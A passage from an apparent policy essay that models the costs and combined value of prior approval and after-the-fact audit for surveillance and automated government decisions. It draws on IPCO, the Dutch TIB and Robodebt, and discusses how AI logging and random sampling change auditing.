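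L is the hardest number to estimate. A wrongly claimed debt has a stated amount, but nobody can say precisely how much it harms a person when an officer reads their messages. The European Court of Human Rights also requires some safeguards regardless of their cost. The model is more useful for comparing actions and finding which assumption matters most than for putting a monetary value on privacy.

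### What prior review costs in practice

As a rough estimate, each IPCO review costs about £47. That is its 2025/26 budget of £15.31 million divided by the roughly 328,000 decisions its staff and judges made in 2024.

That average mixes routine requests for phone records, which staff decide in large numbers, with warrants that a judge must read. It also includes the cost of almost 400 inspections a year, so it overstates what IPCO spends on approvals. But it leaves out the work of the officers who write the applications and the officials and ministers who read them first.

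IPCO's own cost for the judges' cases was at most about £2,120 each, which is its whole budget divided by all 7,215 cases. That is less than the £2,800 benefit in the second example. The TIB's budget is probably a better guide to the cost of reviewing a serious request, since the board does little except prior review. It works out at about €470 a request, or roughly £400. At that cost, prior review would not be worthwhile in the first example but would easily be worthwhile in the second.

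An approver with few cases can be much more expensive per case. Canada's Office of the Intelligence Commissioner may spend about C$2.7 million in a year, according to its *Quarterly Financial Report*. If an office with that budget decided 50 cases a year, each would cost about C$54,000. Such an office needs lawyers and secure premises however few applications it receives, so a small country or a new regulator may do better to share an approver between agencies.

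Deciding requests quickly also takes money. IPCO's staff aim to decide the most urgent communications data requests they handle within six working hours, less urgent ones by the end of the next working day, and routine ones by the end of the sixth working day. IPCO warned that further cuts to its funding could mean longer waits, fewer inspections or less thorough ones. When one office pays for both checks, a rise in applications can therefore unintentionally weaken the audit.

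### When one check makes the other less useful, or more

The same invented numbers show how far the checks overlap. This table uses the first example and leaves out the cost of the checks.

| Checks in use | Average loss per action | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | £1,000 | £0 |
| Audit only | £682.50 | £317.50 |
| Prior review only | £600 | £400 |
| Both | £409.50 | £590.50 |

The savings from each check alone add up to £717.50, but using both saves only £590.50, because each prevents some harm that the other would have prevented. A government that already has one good check should judge the second by how much of the remaining harm it would prevent, and may reasonably decide against it.

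Audit has a cost advantage because auditors don't have to examine every action. Adding audit to prior review saves £190.50 per action, and auditors examine one action in ten, so they could spend up to £1,905 on each file before the audit cost more than it saved. But £300 of the £317.50 that audit saves on its own comes from deterrence. If officials don't expect any consequences, audit saves only what it recovers, and the main reason to have it is the repairs that follow.

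The table assumes that neither check changes how well the other works, which is often wrong. Officers who know that an inspector will later compare their application with the files have a reason to tell the truth in it, and honest applications help the reviewer stop more harmful actions. If the audit raised the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops from 40% to 70%, prior review would be worth £478 per action, compared with £400 without an audit. In this example, each check is worth more with the other than alone once that share passes about 59%.

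Approval also makes an auditor's job easier. A warrant sets limits on whom the agency may watch, how and for how long, and an inspector can compare those limits with what happened. MI5's overrunning cameras were a clear breach because each authorisation had an end date. Without one, the inspectors would first have had to argue about how long was reasonable. IPCO is building a feature into its new warrant system that will let judges mark warrants for inspection. A judge who has doubts about a warrant, but not enough to refuse it, could then have inspectors check whether those doubts were right.

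The two checks can also fail together. Suppose an approver catches half of all faulty applications, and an auditor who reads every file also catches half. If their misses are independent, about a quarter of the faulty applications get past both. If both miss the same half because those applications contain a convincing lie, half get past, and the audit reassures people without catching anything the approver missed.

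MI5's assurances about its data store misled ministers and judges, and inspectors did not find the fault until MI5 admitted it. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) observe in *Learning from Oversight* that some scholars assume expert officials will systematically mislead the legislators who oversee them, while others assume oversight is enough to control the problem. The British cases support neither assumption, since MI5 also reported many of its own errors. It matters more whether the auditor has a source that the agency did not write, such as system logs, payslips, satellite images or an interview with the person affected. Paying a second official to read the same file is poor value by comparison.

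### What AI changes

AI systems can record every query, score and decision, which makes auditing cheaper and more thorough. For some faults, auditors can check every case instead of a sample. For example, a short program could compare the time of each covert camera's last picture with the end of its authorisation and list all the overruns. In the model, this raises s from 0.1 to 1. A program can't so easily settle whether the camera was necessary, so people still have to read a sample of the reasons.

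Sampling works well for common faults. If 1% of a system's decisions contain a fault and auditors examine 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty decision, because the chance that all 300 are sound is 0.99^300, or about 5%. This assumes that they recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to 78%, and they need to examine about 600 decisions to bring it back to 95%.

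The same sample of 300 is almost useless for finding a single rogue action among 100,000, such as an officer looking up a former partner. The chance that the sample includes it is 0.3%. Auditors would need to examine 95,000 actions to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Logs can narrow the search. Suppose software picks out the 1,000 most suspicious actions and has a 90% chance of including the rogue one. If auditors then examine 300 of those, their chance of finding it rises from 0.3% to 27%. They would still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

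Finding a common fault early is especially valuable when software makes the decisions. Suppose a welfare system sends 20,000 letters a week, as Robodebt did, and a fault makes 1% of them wrong. That is 200 wrong letters a week, or 10,400 a year. A weekly sample of 300 would probably find the fault in the first week. The saving is far larger than the model's estimate, which includes only what auditors recover from past harm and leaves out the wrong letters that a repair would prevent. But the saving depends on someone making the repair, and the FBI's auditors reported a growing problem for about five years before the software changed.

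Prior review gets more expensive as the number of decisions grows. At IPCO's average cost of £47 per review, reviewing 20,000 letters a week would cost about £49 million a year, more than three times IPCO's whole budget. The letters would also have to wait for a reviewer.

Approving the system once spreads the cost over all its decisions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful review costs £500,000 and the system will make 500,000 decisions, or £1 per decision. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of a serious fault that would wrongly charge people £1,000 in a tenth of those decisions. The fault would cost them £50 million, so the expected loss is £2.5 million. A review that caught half of such faults would save an average of £1.25 million, well above its cost. The review would not catch a fault that developed later, so the agency would still need the weekly samples.

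Reviewers could use AI to reduce their workload. In late 2024, IPCO began exploring where such tools might help its work, and it says it will not let them make its decisions. A tool that checks whether an application is complete, or compares it with earlier ones, could save a judge time without much risk. A tool that summarises the application is riskier, because a judge who reads only the summary may miss what it leaves out. An inspector who later uses the same tool may miss the same thing.

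### Mixing the two

A government can use different checks for different actions, most obviously by sorting actions by risk. If each review costs £400 and the first example's other numbers stay the same, approving each action separately is worth the cost once the expected harm, pL, exceeds about £1,465. Below that level, the agency could rely on system approval and random audits. Secret actions and irreversible ones belong in the higher-risk group because complaints and compensation do so little for the victims.

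Sorting gives agencies a reason to put actions in the wrong group. For example, the share of communications data requests given IPCO's highest priority grade more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, reaching 25%, and this delayed routine requests. Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the grade, and after IPCO took this up with them, the share fell to 18% by November. Agencies may also be tempted to describe a risky action as minor, which is more dangerous, so auditors should sample the low-risk group too.

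For urgent actions, the agency can start at once and have an independent reviewer decide within days, as British law allows for surveillance warrants. This avoids most of the harm from delay. The value of the review then depends on how much of the harm from the action has already happened. Suppose an unjustified phone tap would last 180 days, doing equal harm each day, and a judge stops it after five. In the first example, the review would be worth about £265 instead of £273. A review after an air strike is worth nothing to the victims. The urgent route therefore suits actions that continue for some time, and should be much harder to use for those that are over in an hour.

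A third design is an approval that expires unless an auditor has examined the results. In Britain, long undercover police operations are already inspected before a judge considers renewing their approval. Since 2024, the secret notices that the British government can give to telecommunications companies must also come up for renewal within two years. IPCO welcomed this because a notice that hardly changes might otherwise never come to its attention.

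The law could make an AI system's renewal depend on an audit of a random sample of its decisions, but the rule needs careful design. The table compares an acceptable system, with a fault in one decision in 1,000, and a bad one, with a fault in one in 100. It assumes auditors recognise every fault.

| Condition for renewal | Chance that the acceptable system passes | Chance that the bad system passes |
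|---|---|---|
| No faults in 300 decisions | 74% | 5% |
| At most one fault in 300 | 96% | 20% |
| At most three faults in 1,000 | 98% | 1% |

A rule that allows no faults would shut down the acceptable system about a quarter of the time, and a rule that allows one fault would let through a fifth of the bad systems. The larger sample distinguishes acceptable systems from bad ones much better, and reviewing 700 more files is little extra work for a system that makes thousands of decisions a week.

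The expiry date also gives an agency a reason to want its auditors properly staffed, because it loses the system if they are late. The Dutch staffing delays had a similar effect when the TIB refused to let the new powers run without a working supervisor. But renewal may become a formality once an agency depends on the system. IPCO's statistics list 482 renewals of long undercover deployments between 2020 and 2024, and judges refused none of them. Inspections may have led forces to fix or end weak operations before seeking renewal, but the figures do not show how often. Publishing the auditor's results with each renewal, where secrecy allows, would let outsiders judge whether the approver had taken them seriously.
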